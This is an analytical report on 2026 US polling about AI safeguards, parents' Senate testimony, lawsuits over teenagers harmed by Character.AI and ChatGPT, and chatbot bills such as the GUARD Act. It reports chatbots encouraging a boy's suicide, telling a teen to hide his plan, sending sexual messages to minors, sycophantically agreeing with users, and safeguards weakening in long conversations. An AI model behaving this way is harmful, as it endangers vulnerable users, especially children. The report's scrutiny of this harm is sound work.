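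The item on a child's suicide assumes that a court has already found the technology responsible. The parties in a real case usually dispute that point, so agreement with the item gives little guidance on how easy it should be to sue. The other liability item covers "inaccurate" information as well as dangerous information. A voter who agreed with it while thinking of a suicidal teenager might not have meant to make a company pay for every harmful factual error.

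### Missing costs

Apart from the candidate question's reference to China, none of the published items mentions a drawback to safeguards. The alliance does not report asking voters whether they would still want safeguards if they had to show identification to use a chatbot, pay more for it or wait longer for new products.

Other pollsters have asked voters about AI safeguards while mentioning their drawbacks, and support usually falls but does not disappear. In a poll that the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress published with *Instead of Listening to Americans*, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions also differ in other ways, so the 22-point gap is only weak evidence of how much trade-offs matter to voters.

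The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, is the most direct attempt to address this problem. In most of its policy questions, the institute had voters choose between options and gave the strongest objection to each. Voters still preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. This is good evidence that OnMessage's large majority for safeguards was not just due to soft questions. The survey also has limits, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and recruited its respondents through opt-in panels.

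Support also seems to shrink when a question is about a specific bill rather than safeguards in general. The Institute for Family Studies, which sits on the alliance's policy council, surveyed voters about preemption three times in 2025, with samples of 1,000 or 2,000. Its *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes the opposition to preemption as overwhelming and bipartisan. Yet the institute titled one account of its polling "Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin" and another, on putting preemption into the defence bill, "Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1". Three to one is still a heavy defeat for preemption, but politicians vote on particular bills, and OnMessage's ratio of about eight to one is closer to the result for the general question.

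### Three errors in reporting the results

Mitchell wrote that 81% of voters "support government guardrails to protect consumers and children". The alliance had said only that AI companies "should have safeguards". Companies can adopt safeguards voluntarily, so a voter could choose that answer without wanting a new law. Mitchell's reading is plausible because the same voters supported government action on liability, but they were answering a different question.

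The alliance itself made the second error. The narrator of its launch video says that "83 percent of Americans" are worried about where AI is headed, and Axios quoted the line. But OnMessage had surveyed only likely voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics than adults in general. The error did little harm, because the figure is close to what an independent pollster found among all adults later that month.

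The third is also in the alliance's release, which lists the statement about billionaires buying off politicians among "specific policy proposals". The statement is an accusation, and a voter can agree with it without supporting any policy. The 86% figure shows widespread distrust of money in politics, which may help the alliance campaign, but it is not evidence of support for AI rules.

### Independent polls

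The closest independent check is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 randomly chosen adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, two weeks after OnMessage's survey. It found that 80% were concerned about AI, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. That is close enough to OnMessage's 83% to make the alliance's headline figure believable. Quinnipiac also reported that 38% were "very concerned" and 42% "somewhat concerned", a breakdown the alliance left out. If OnMessage's 83% divided in the same way, fewer than half of likely voters were very concerned.

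Quinnipiac also found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 13% thought it was. This is better evidence for the alliance's position than the alliance's own question about safeguards, because Quinnipiac asked directly about government. In a survey that ran from mid-February to 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% said the government had done "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

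Answers about the overall value of AI are less stable. Smith's *Poll* (2026) reported that 57% of registered voters in the NBC News survey thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. But when the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters the same month whether AI would be helpful or hurtful to humanity on balance, 39% said helpful, 36% said hurtful and 25% were unsure (*March 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus*, 2026). A company opposed to regulation could reasonably cite Echelon's result. The result suggests that many people who want rules also expect AI to do some good, which fits the alliance's description of itself as "pro-innovation".

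Roser's comparison of five surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, all with randomly recruited respondents, helps explain such differences. The size of the results varied considerably with the wording and answer options. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet in all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's question, the ratio of concerned to excited respondents rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

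By the autumn, public opinion was if anything more cautious. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% held that view, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Thinking AI is moving too fast doesn't imply support for any particular law, but about 8 in 10 adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If the argument about China is that weak with the public, OnMessage's second candidate would probably have lost even with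 a more sympathetic description.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The alliance's poll release is about children, liability and political money, so the alliance has hardly tried to use this fear about survival in its campaign.

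### The claim about Republican primary voters

The alliance said in its release that the public, "especially Republican primary voters", overwhelmingly supported guardrails, but it gave no figures for those voters. This is the most serious omission for a conservative organisation that exists partly to persuade Republican politicians, who fear losing primaries.

Independent polls give some reason to doubt the word "especially". In Quinnipiac's March survey, 49% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned narrows the gap, to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans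 thought AI was developing too fast.

Republican primary voters are a smaller and more committed group than Republicans in general, and they may worry less about AI but dislike the technology companies more. Even so, it would be surprising if they wanted safeguards more than other voters did. The alliance may have meant only that it most wanted politicians to notice this group.

The weaker claim, that most Republicans support some safeguards, has better evidence behind it. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, surveyed 750 Republican voters. According to ARI (2026), 77% supported a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI for national security risks before its release, and 13% opposed it. ARI told respondents that President Trump was considering the plan, which surely raised support. The alliance's side did less well a year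 earlier, when Common Sense Media asked about the moratorium in Trump's own budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* put Republican opposition at 50% and support at 31%. Opponents had a clear lead even though Trump wanted the bill, but Republicans were far from the near-unanimity in OnMessage's results.

### Polls for the other side

Opponents of strict rules can write leading questions too. The Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,170 likely voters for *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future*. It asked whether it should be easier or more difficult for companies to develop AI that "helps researchers find cures for rare diseases" or that aims to cut the cost of groceries and gasoline. Few voters would have a reason to answer "more difficult". Cicero's questions leave out the risks of the technology, just as OnMessage's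 leave out the costs of regulation, so a majority on either survey would be a poor guide to what voters would accept in an actual law.

A better argument for caution is that opinions may not be settled, so an industry campaign might still change minds. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster who helps run the Fox News poll, said in June that attitudes about AI's efficacy and regulation "remain fluid" (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). But poll results on whether government should act changed little from March to September. In another Fox News poll, in May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

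### Whether AI decides votes

The alliance claims that siding with Big Tech is "politically toxic." For that to be true, a large majority must support safeguards, and voters must also care enough to vote against a candidate who sides with Big Tech. OnMessage's candidate question cannot test whether they do, because it gave voters only one issue to consider and, as the alliance reports it, no party labels.

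Polls on priorities suggest that few voters put AI first. In a May and June survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Nearly all of that 27% left AI out of their top two, so people evidently can hold an alarming opinion about AI and still vote on prices or immigration.

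Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* described research by the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

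Some evidence suggests that industry money can also hurt the candidates who receive it. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported on an October poll in which AI campaign money did more damage than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. This supports the alliance's warning, but the poll shows only what voters say when a pollster draws their attention to the money. In a real campaign, many voters never learn who paid for an advertisement.

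Polls of actual contests have been harder to interpret. Before the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future and Public First had spent a combined $2.55 million for and against Alex Bores. Each then shared a poll with the newsletter Transformer, whose *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's. Since the polls differed on whether Bores was ahead, they are unlikely to show how much AI is affecting the race.

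Four days before the November election, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported broad support for safety measures in Iowa. Ashley Hinson, whom the alliance backed for the Senate there, still lost. Her defeat shows that even this level of support for safeguards was not enough for a candidate to win in a bad year for her party, but it doesn't show that voters had changed their minds about safeguards.

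If AI did change votes in 2026, data centres are a more likely cause than chatbots. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become prominent in major races. In Quinnipiac's March survey, adults opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. A data centre is easier to vote against than a chatbot because it has a location, affects local electricity bills and usually has a public official who approved it. The alliance published no poll question about data centres.

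## The parents' testimony and the evidence that chatbots harm children

Voters were already worried about AI when the Alliance for a Better Future launched, and its launch video uses parents' testimony to Congress to show the dangers. In its release, the alliance described them as parents whose children had been hurt by chatbots "and even coached to suicide". It named only one of them, Mandi Furniss of Texas, who appears in the video as "Jane Doe".

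Furniss testified under that name on 16 September 2025, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Megan Garcia of Florida and Matthew Raine of California also testified, and one or both may appear in the video. Mitchell wrote that a mother in the video describes a chatbot coaching her son to suicide. This may be Garcia, who was the only bereaved mother to speak that day.

### Three families at a Senate hearing

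The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), contains sworn statements from all three parents but no reply from the companies. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but none came.

Furniss's son, who is autistic, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and over. Users of the app talk to AI characters, some of which play friends or lovers. Within months, Furniss said, he became paranoid, had daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. She later found that chatbots had sent him sexual messages and mocked the family's Christian faith. One had written that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had used parental controls and kept him off social media.

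Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a romantic partner. Garcia said that when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never replied that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. On his last night, he asked about coming "home" to it, and it urged him to.

Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and his father said it became his closest companion within a few months. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT advised him to hide it. Raine said the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

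The messages are the strongest part of this evidence, because the families recovered them and their lawyers submitted some to the courts. Parents have a harder time proving how the messages affected their children. Furniss came closest when she said that her son's first self-inflicted injuries dated from the same time as a message in which a chatbot described self-harm as a relief.

At the hearing, Hawley asked Furniss whether Character.AI had "offered" her $100, and she agreed that it had. Her written statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), says instead that the company was relying on a user contract, supposedly accepted by her son at 15. The contract capped the company's liability at $100, which is a harsh term to enforce against a child but not an offer of compensation.

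In April 2026, Garcia, Furniss and both of Adam's parents wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees to ask for tough protections, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

### The mistake about Furniss's son, and other kinds of harm

Mitchell described Furniss as "a parent who lost her son to suicide", but Furniss's own accounts contradict this. She told the Senate that her son was living in a residential treatment centre, and wrote that the family was grieving a child who was "gone, but still alive". Two months later she repeated her allegations under her own name, and Penley (2025), in *Texas family sues Character.AI*, again reported self-harm and violence but no death. The alliance did not make this mistake in its release. Mitchell may have confused Furniss with another mother in the video.

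The release also quotes Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina "who lost his son to sextortion". Sextortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The blackmailer is human, so a rule about what chatbots may say to children would do little to prevent it. Guffey's quotation is about the failure to protect children from social media, which he does not want legislators to repeat with AI. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but his son's death is not evidence about chatbots.

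In July the alliance again combined the two kinds of harm when it announced "250 American Reasons", a series of profiles of 250 children harmed by "AI-powered and algorithmic platforms" (Alliance for a Better Future, 2026). That phrase is broad enough to include ordinary social media, so the figure can't be taken as a count of chatbot victims.

The first profile is of Juliana, a 13-year-old who confided in a chatbot before her death in 2023. According to the alliance, the chatbot once suggested that she wait until morning to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* identifies the product as Character.AI and adds that the conversations became extremely sexual, a detail the alliance leaves out. Her family made these allegations in a lawsuit.

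### What the courts have and have not decided

Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product so far as Garcia complained of defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Conway also declined to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, though the Free Speech Center reported that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

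Critics of the ruling included the law professor Eric Goldman, who called it "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought several of the judge's conclusions might not survive once the companies could present evidence. He also wrote that Sewell "arguably" took the chatbot's replies as encouragement to die. That was likely to be disputed at a trial, since "come home" meant something different inside the role play than it did to a boy who was thinking of suicide.

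In January 2026, before any trial, the companies settled with Garcia and in four other cases from New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The families' law firm told Legal Newsline that the agreement covered every suit it had filed against Character.AI, which would include Furniss's. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and companies sometimes settle even weak cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

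The cases against OpenAI are ongoing. Adam's parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. In its reply, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

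Both sides' figures may be right. Adam's father conceded in his written testimony that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but he complains that it then continued the conversation. The 1,275 mentions of suicide may include messages recommending a hotline, so they are not a count of encouragements. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it less likely that ChatGPT was the only cause, but a vulnerable boy is also the kind of user whom bad advice could harm most.

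In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others in the San Francisco Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Most of these cases concern adults, although the alliance talks about children. Of the eight cases summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five concern deaths, and only Adam and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, were minors. The oldest person who died was 48.

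The grouped cases were still at an early stage in August, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge had just approved the plaintiffs' legal team. Families are still filing new cases, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

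### What the companies changed

OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company hoped to improve how it blocks harmful content and make emergency services easier to reach. On the day of the Senate hearing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for software to estimate which users are under 18 and give them a different version of ChatGPT. Insurance Journal (2025) listed further plans, including limits on conversations about suicide and a control that would let parents block access at set hours.

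Character.AI went further in the autumn of 2025, when it said it would stop users under 18 from having any back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. It referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology, without conceding anything about any particular child. But the decision weakens the argument that such a restriction is impractical, at least for a company whose main product is role play. Teenagers would lose more if the same rule applied to ChatGPT, which many of them use for schoolwork.

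### How a chatbot could harm a young user

The parents, their lawyers and the hearing's two expert witnesses gave broadly the same explanation, starting with the fact that companies that earn money from attention or subscriptions gain when users stay longer. Chatbots are also available all night. Garcia cited public reports that users average more than two hours a day with Character.AI's chatbots. In their motion to the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for ChatGPT users blamed several features for fostering dependency, including a memory that stores intimate details and a tendency to prolong conversations.

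The chatbot also tends to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. So if a boy types that his parents don't care about him, the chatbot may agree, where a friend might have objected. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that young people need minor conflicts with others to learn empathy, compromise and resilience.

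Agreement probably carries more weight when it seems to come from someone who cares. A companion chatbot can remember a secret, tell users it loves them and claim to understand them better than their families do. Prinstein said that puberty makes adolescents unusually sensitive to social feedback, while their self-control is still developing. Time with the chatbot can also replace time with the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

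If the user then becomes suicidal, the safeguards may fail. Developers train chatbots to answer suicidal messages with sympathy and a hotline number. But a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so weeks of dark messages or an ongoing role play may make it less likely to respond that way. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

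Finally, no human takes over when a chatbot user talks about suicide. A school counsellor who hears a pupil describe a plan for suicide can ring the parents and stay in the room. Garcia said that Character.AI had no way to alert an adult about Sewell, and ChatGPT kept responding to Adam after he ignored the hotline number.

The evidence for the weakening of safeguards is good, because the company with the most to lose by admitting it has admitted it. The evidence that attachment to a chatbot makes a healthy teenager ill is much weaker. When asked about early signs of trouble, the parents mentioned isolation, lost interest in family activities and falling grades. Prinstein replied that some of these are signs of depression. A depressed teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already withdrawing from other people, and the chatbot may then make things worse. Prinstein said researchers "desperately"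 needed to do more work on long-term effects.

### How many teenagers use companion chatbots

At the hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that three in four teenagers were "already using AI companions". The figure comes from the group's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used a companion at least once and that 52% used one regularly, at least a few times a month. Politicians have exaggerated the larger figure. Hawley, for example, said that over 70% of American children "are now using these AI products", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senators Push Crackdown On AI Chatbots*. The survey covered only teenagers, and the 72% includes those who had used a companion only once.

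Torney also said that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. That figure covers all uses of AI, including homework help, so it does not show how many parents are unaware that their children use AI companions. Duffy cited a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said they used chatbots daily, but that figure is not limited to companions either.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

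Testing chatbots on suicidal children would be unethical, so researchers pose as such children instead. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine opened Meta AI accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Torney told the Senate Judiciary Committee that only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help, even when the testers plainly mentioned suicide. Meta AI also brought up suicide and disordered eating again in later conversations without being prompted.

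The psychiatrist Andrew Clark ran a smaller test with a clearer design in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten therapy and companion chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, two from each teenager, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. None of the ten opposed all six.

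Companies object that such tests are artificial. Senator Blackburn read out a Meta spokesman's response to an earlier press investigation of sexual conversations with minors, in which he called the use described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair about frequency, because tests cannot measure how often real teenagers have these conversations. But it is a poor defence of the safeguards, which Meta built for users like a 14-year-old who says plainly that he wants to die. The objection is stronger against testers who set out to defeat a product's protections, as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation did with a character on the chatbot Grok that the center describes as meant for children.

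These results also go out of date quickly because companies replace their models several times a year. Both tests came before most of the changes that OpenAI and Character.AI made for minors.

### Evidence of benefit

Many young people believe chatbots help them. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found the advice helpful. These ratings deserve some weight, especially where a young person has nobody else to ask. But users would probably give high ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them, whether or not it did them any good.

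Heinz and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave some of 210 adults access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot their team had built, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial shows that a chatbot can help under supervision. This gives some support to the alliance's claim that developers could build AI that is good for families, but the trial did not test commercial companion chatbots or unsupervised use by children.

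*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a study in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

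None of these three studies can show what a companion chatbot does to a 14-year-old over a year. Two tested adults, and McBain's team asked young people for their opinions only once.

### Why individual cases cannot give a rate of harm

Garcia told the Senate that what happened to her son was "not a rare or isolated case". She may be right, but a list of cases cannot show how common such harm is. That requires the number of children harmed, the number who used the product, and an estimate of how many would have come to the same harm without it. Lawsuits cover only some of the children harmed, because some families never look at the chat history and lawyers choose the cases with the worst messages.

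The third number is the hardest to find. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and troubled teenagers were no more likely than others to try a companion chatbot, about three in four teenagers who attempt suicide would still have tried one, because about three in four of all teenagers have. Parents would still find disturbing conversations on some of their phones. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 700 million weekly users the company claimed in August, that is about a million people of all ages each week. Some of them will die whatever the chatbot replies, and it may have talked others out of suicide, but those cases do not appear in any lawsuit.

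The cases still have value as evidence because a single conversation can prove that a safeguard failed, and a legislator may reasonably decide that a product marketed to 12-year-olds should never fail in that way. How often such failures happen matters more for a broad measure such as a ban for all minors, which would also take chatbots away from teenagers who are not harmed by them or who benefit from them.

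A study would produce better data if it measured teenagers' mental health before they began using AI companions and then followed users and similar non-users for several years. Companies could also let independent researchers compare chat records with hospital and death records, under strict privacy rules. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors within a short period, so researchers could check whether its heaviest young users did better or worse afterwards than similar teenagers who had never used it.

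The companies hold most of the necessary records. Torney warned in written answers to the Senate that platforms' terms of service leave independent safety testers unsure of their legal position (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission can compel answers, and in September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It demanded details of how they build, test, safeguard and make money from their chatbots (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

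## Age checks, content bans and liability for chatbots

State legislators had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November 2026, without waiting for long-term studies of how chatbots affect children, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The alliance or its policy chair has favoured keeping minors off companion chatbots, barring chatbots from discussing methods of suicide, and making AI companies pay for harm. The alliance's support for a particular bill is clearest on the first of these measures.

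### What the alliance itself has endorsed

On 30 April 2026, Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in the House. The announcement from Moore's office, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), includes a statement from Kelly that the alliance "strongly supports" the bill. She argued that safeguards are "more necessary, not less" because one chatbot can act as tutor, therapist and "suicide coach" around the clock. Earlier that month, she had asked Congress to include the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, in any federal AI law.

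The alliance has been less specific about suicide content and liability. Its March poll asked voters about both, and its launch release presented the results as support for policy proposals, but the poll questions were less detailed than a bill would be. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which sits on the alliance's policy council, campaigns for a product liability bill called the AI LEAD Act. The alliance may well support the bill too, since it resembles what the poll described, but the centre's campaign isn't evidence enough to say so.

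### How the GUARD Act would work

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Senate version in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee rewrote it and approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. More than 60 organisations had backed it by then, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies.

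The committee's text, printed as the U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026), distinguishes chatbots from companions. A chatbot is any service that takes open-ended input and gives replies that nobody fully wrote in advance. A customer-service bot that cannot leave its narrow subject is exempt. An "AI companion" is a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction, and that does at least one of the following:

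- shows persistent affection for the user, or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
- keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

Character.AI plainly fits the definition of a companion, but ChatGPT is harder to classify. It is mainly a general assistant, yet Adam Raine confided in it for months, and its replies to him could count as a simulated emotional interaction. A broad reading would cover any chatbot that responds warmly to a sad user, though a court might limit the term to products built for companionship. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that important definitions remained unclear as more systems adopt personas and respond to people's feelings.

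The age rules apply only to companion chatbots. A company offering one would have to require every user to have an account. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, the company would have to freeze all existing accounts and unfreeze each one only after its user proved to be an adult. It would also have to check new users when they signed up and recheck everyone periodically. Minors would be locked out, as would adults who refused the check, and parents could not consent on a child's behalf.

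The company could accept a government ID, a bank or credit card record, age information from an app store or operating system, or "any other commercially reasonable method". It could not rely only on a typed birth date, or treat users as adults because they share a device or internet address with an adult. It could hire another firm to do the checking but would remain responsible for the result.

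The disclosure rules apply to every chatbot. Companies would have to open each conversation with a notice that the user is talking to an AI system, and remind users at regular intervals that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. They would also have to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human or a licensed professional, such as a therapist.

Violating the age or disclosure rules could cost a company up to $250,000 each time, up from $100,000 in the original bill. The bill also creates two crimes, punishable by fines of the same size but not by prison. One covers sexually explicit conversations with minors, and the other covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew of the behaviour or recklessly disregarded it. Both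 crimes apply to ordinary chatbots as well as companions. The federal Attorney General could seek the civil penalties, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation, but the bill gives families no right to sue.

The House bill that Kelly endorsed appears to keep the original Senate bill's wording. Its text covers anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, while the Senate committee's version covers those who offer one publicly to consumers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned that the original Senate bill could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. The alliance may therefore have endorsed a broader rule than the committee approved that same day. But Moore's office summarised the House bill as a ban on companions for minors, and Kelly may have understood it that way.

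### Congress at the end of 2026

The Senate version went onto the chamber's calendar on 11 May, which made it eligible for a full Senate vote, but it does not appear to have had one by early December. The House version needed a committee vote, which Moore's office was still seeking in May. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described the child-safety measures that senators hoped to pass with the annual defence bill, and the GUARD Act was not among them. If Congress does not pass the Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

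The House had meanwhile passed a different package, the KIDS Act, by a wide margin on 29 June. The PYMNTS article *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) called the future of federal regulation unclear because the Senate had its own versions. The package's chatbot provisions are modest. An August edition of the tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists only two kinds, one of which is a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Law360 reported that several senators called the package "toothless".

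On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four proposals of its own, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which it approved unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee has also approved the CHATBOT Act, sponsored by its chairman, Ted Cruz. A supporter quoted in the committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026) said the bill "puts parents in the driver's seat".

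Littlejohn used almost the same words about the alliance's own programme. But the GUARD Act, which the alliance endorsed, overrides parents who would allow a companion chatbot, so on this point Cruz's approach fits the alliance's language better. A reasonable defence of the Act is that states do not let parents authorise a shop to sell their child cigarettes, and that the Furniss family's parental controls had not kept their son safe. But this defence relies on limiting parental choice, which the alliance usually presents itself as extending.

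### State laws

Several states already regulate companion chatbots, though mostly without requiring age checks. Since November 2025, companies in New York have had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a reminder every three hours for minors. Since July, Tennessee has barred AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals.

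In February the Age Verification Providers Association's *State Laws for AI Chatbots* (2026) noted that no state yet required age checks up front. Extra protections for children applied only when a company had "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor. Such a rule spares adults from showing ID but gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

New York tried to close that gap with a second law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court could also order a company to shut the chatbot down,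 according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Under the New York bill, a 15-year-old could still use a chatbot once the company had removed the prohibited features, whereas the GUARD Act would bar that teenager from companion chatbots altogether. The Business Council of New York State nevertheless complained that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, Bloomberg Government reported. The complaint is plausible if companies find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to build a version for them. Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, called it a model for other states.

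Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had asked for something similar at the federal level. Its statement on the original GUARD Act called for rules on harmful design and for age checks aimed at dangerous features. Fairplay lists the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, among the signatories, so the industry is not alone in arguing for a narrower rule.

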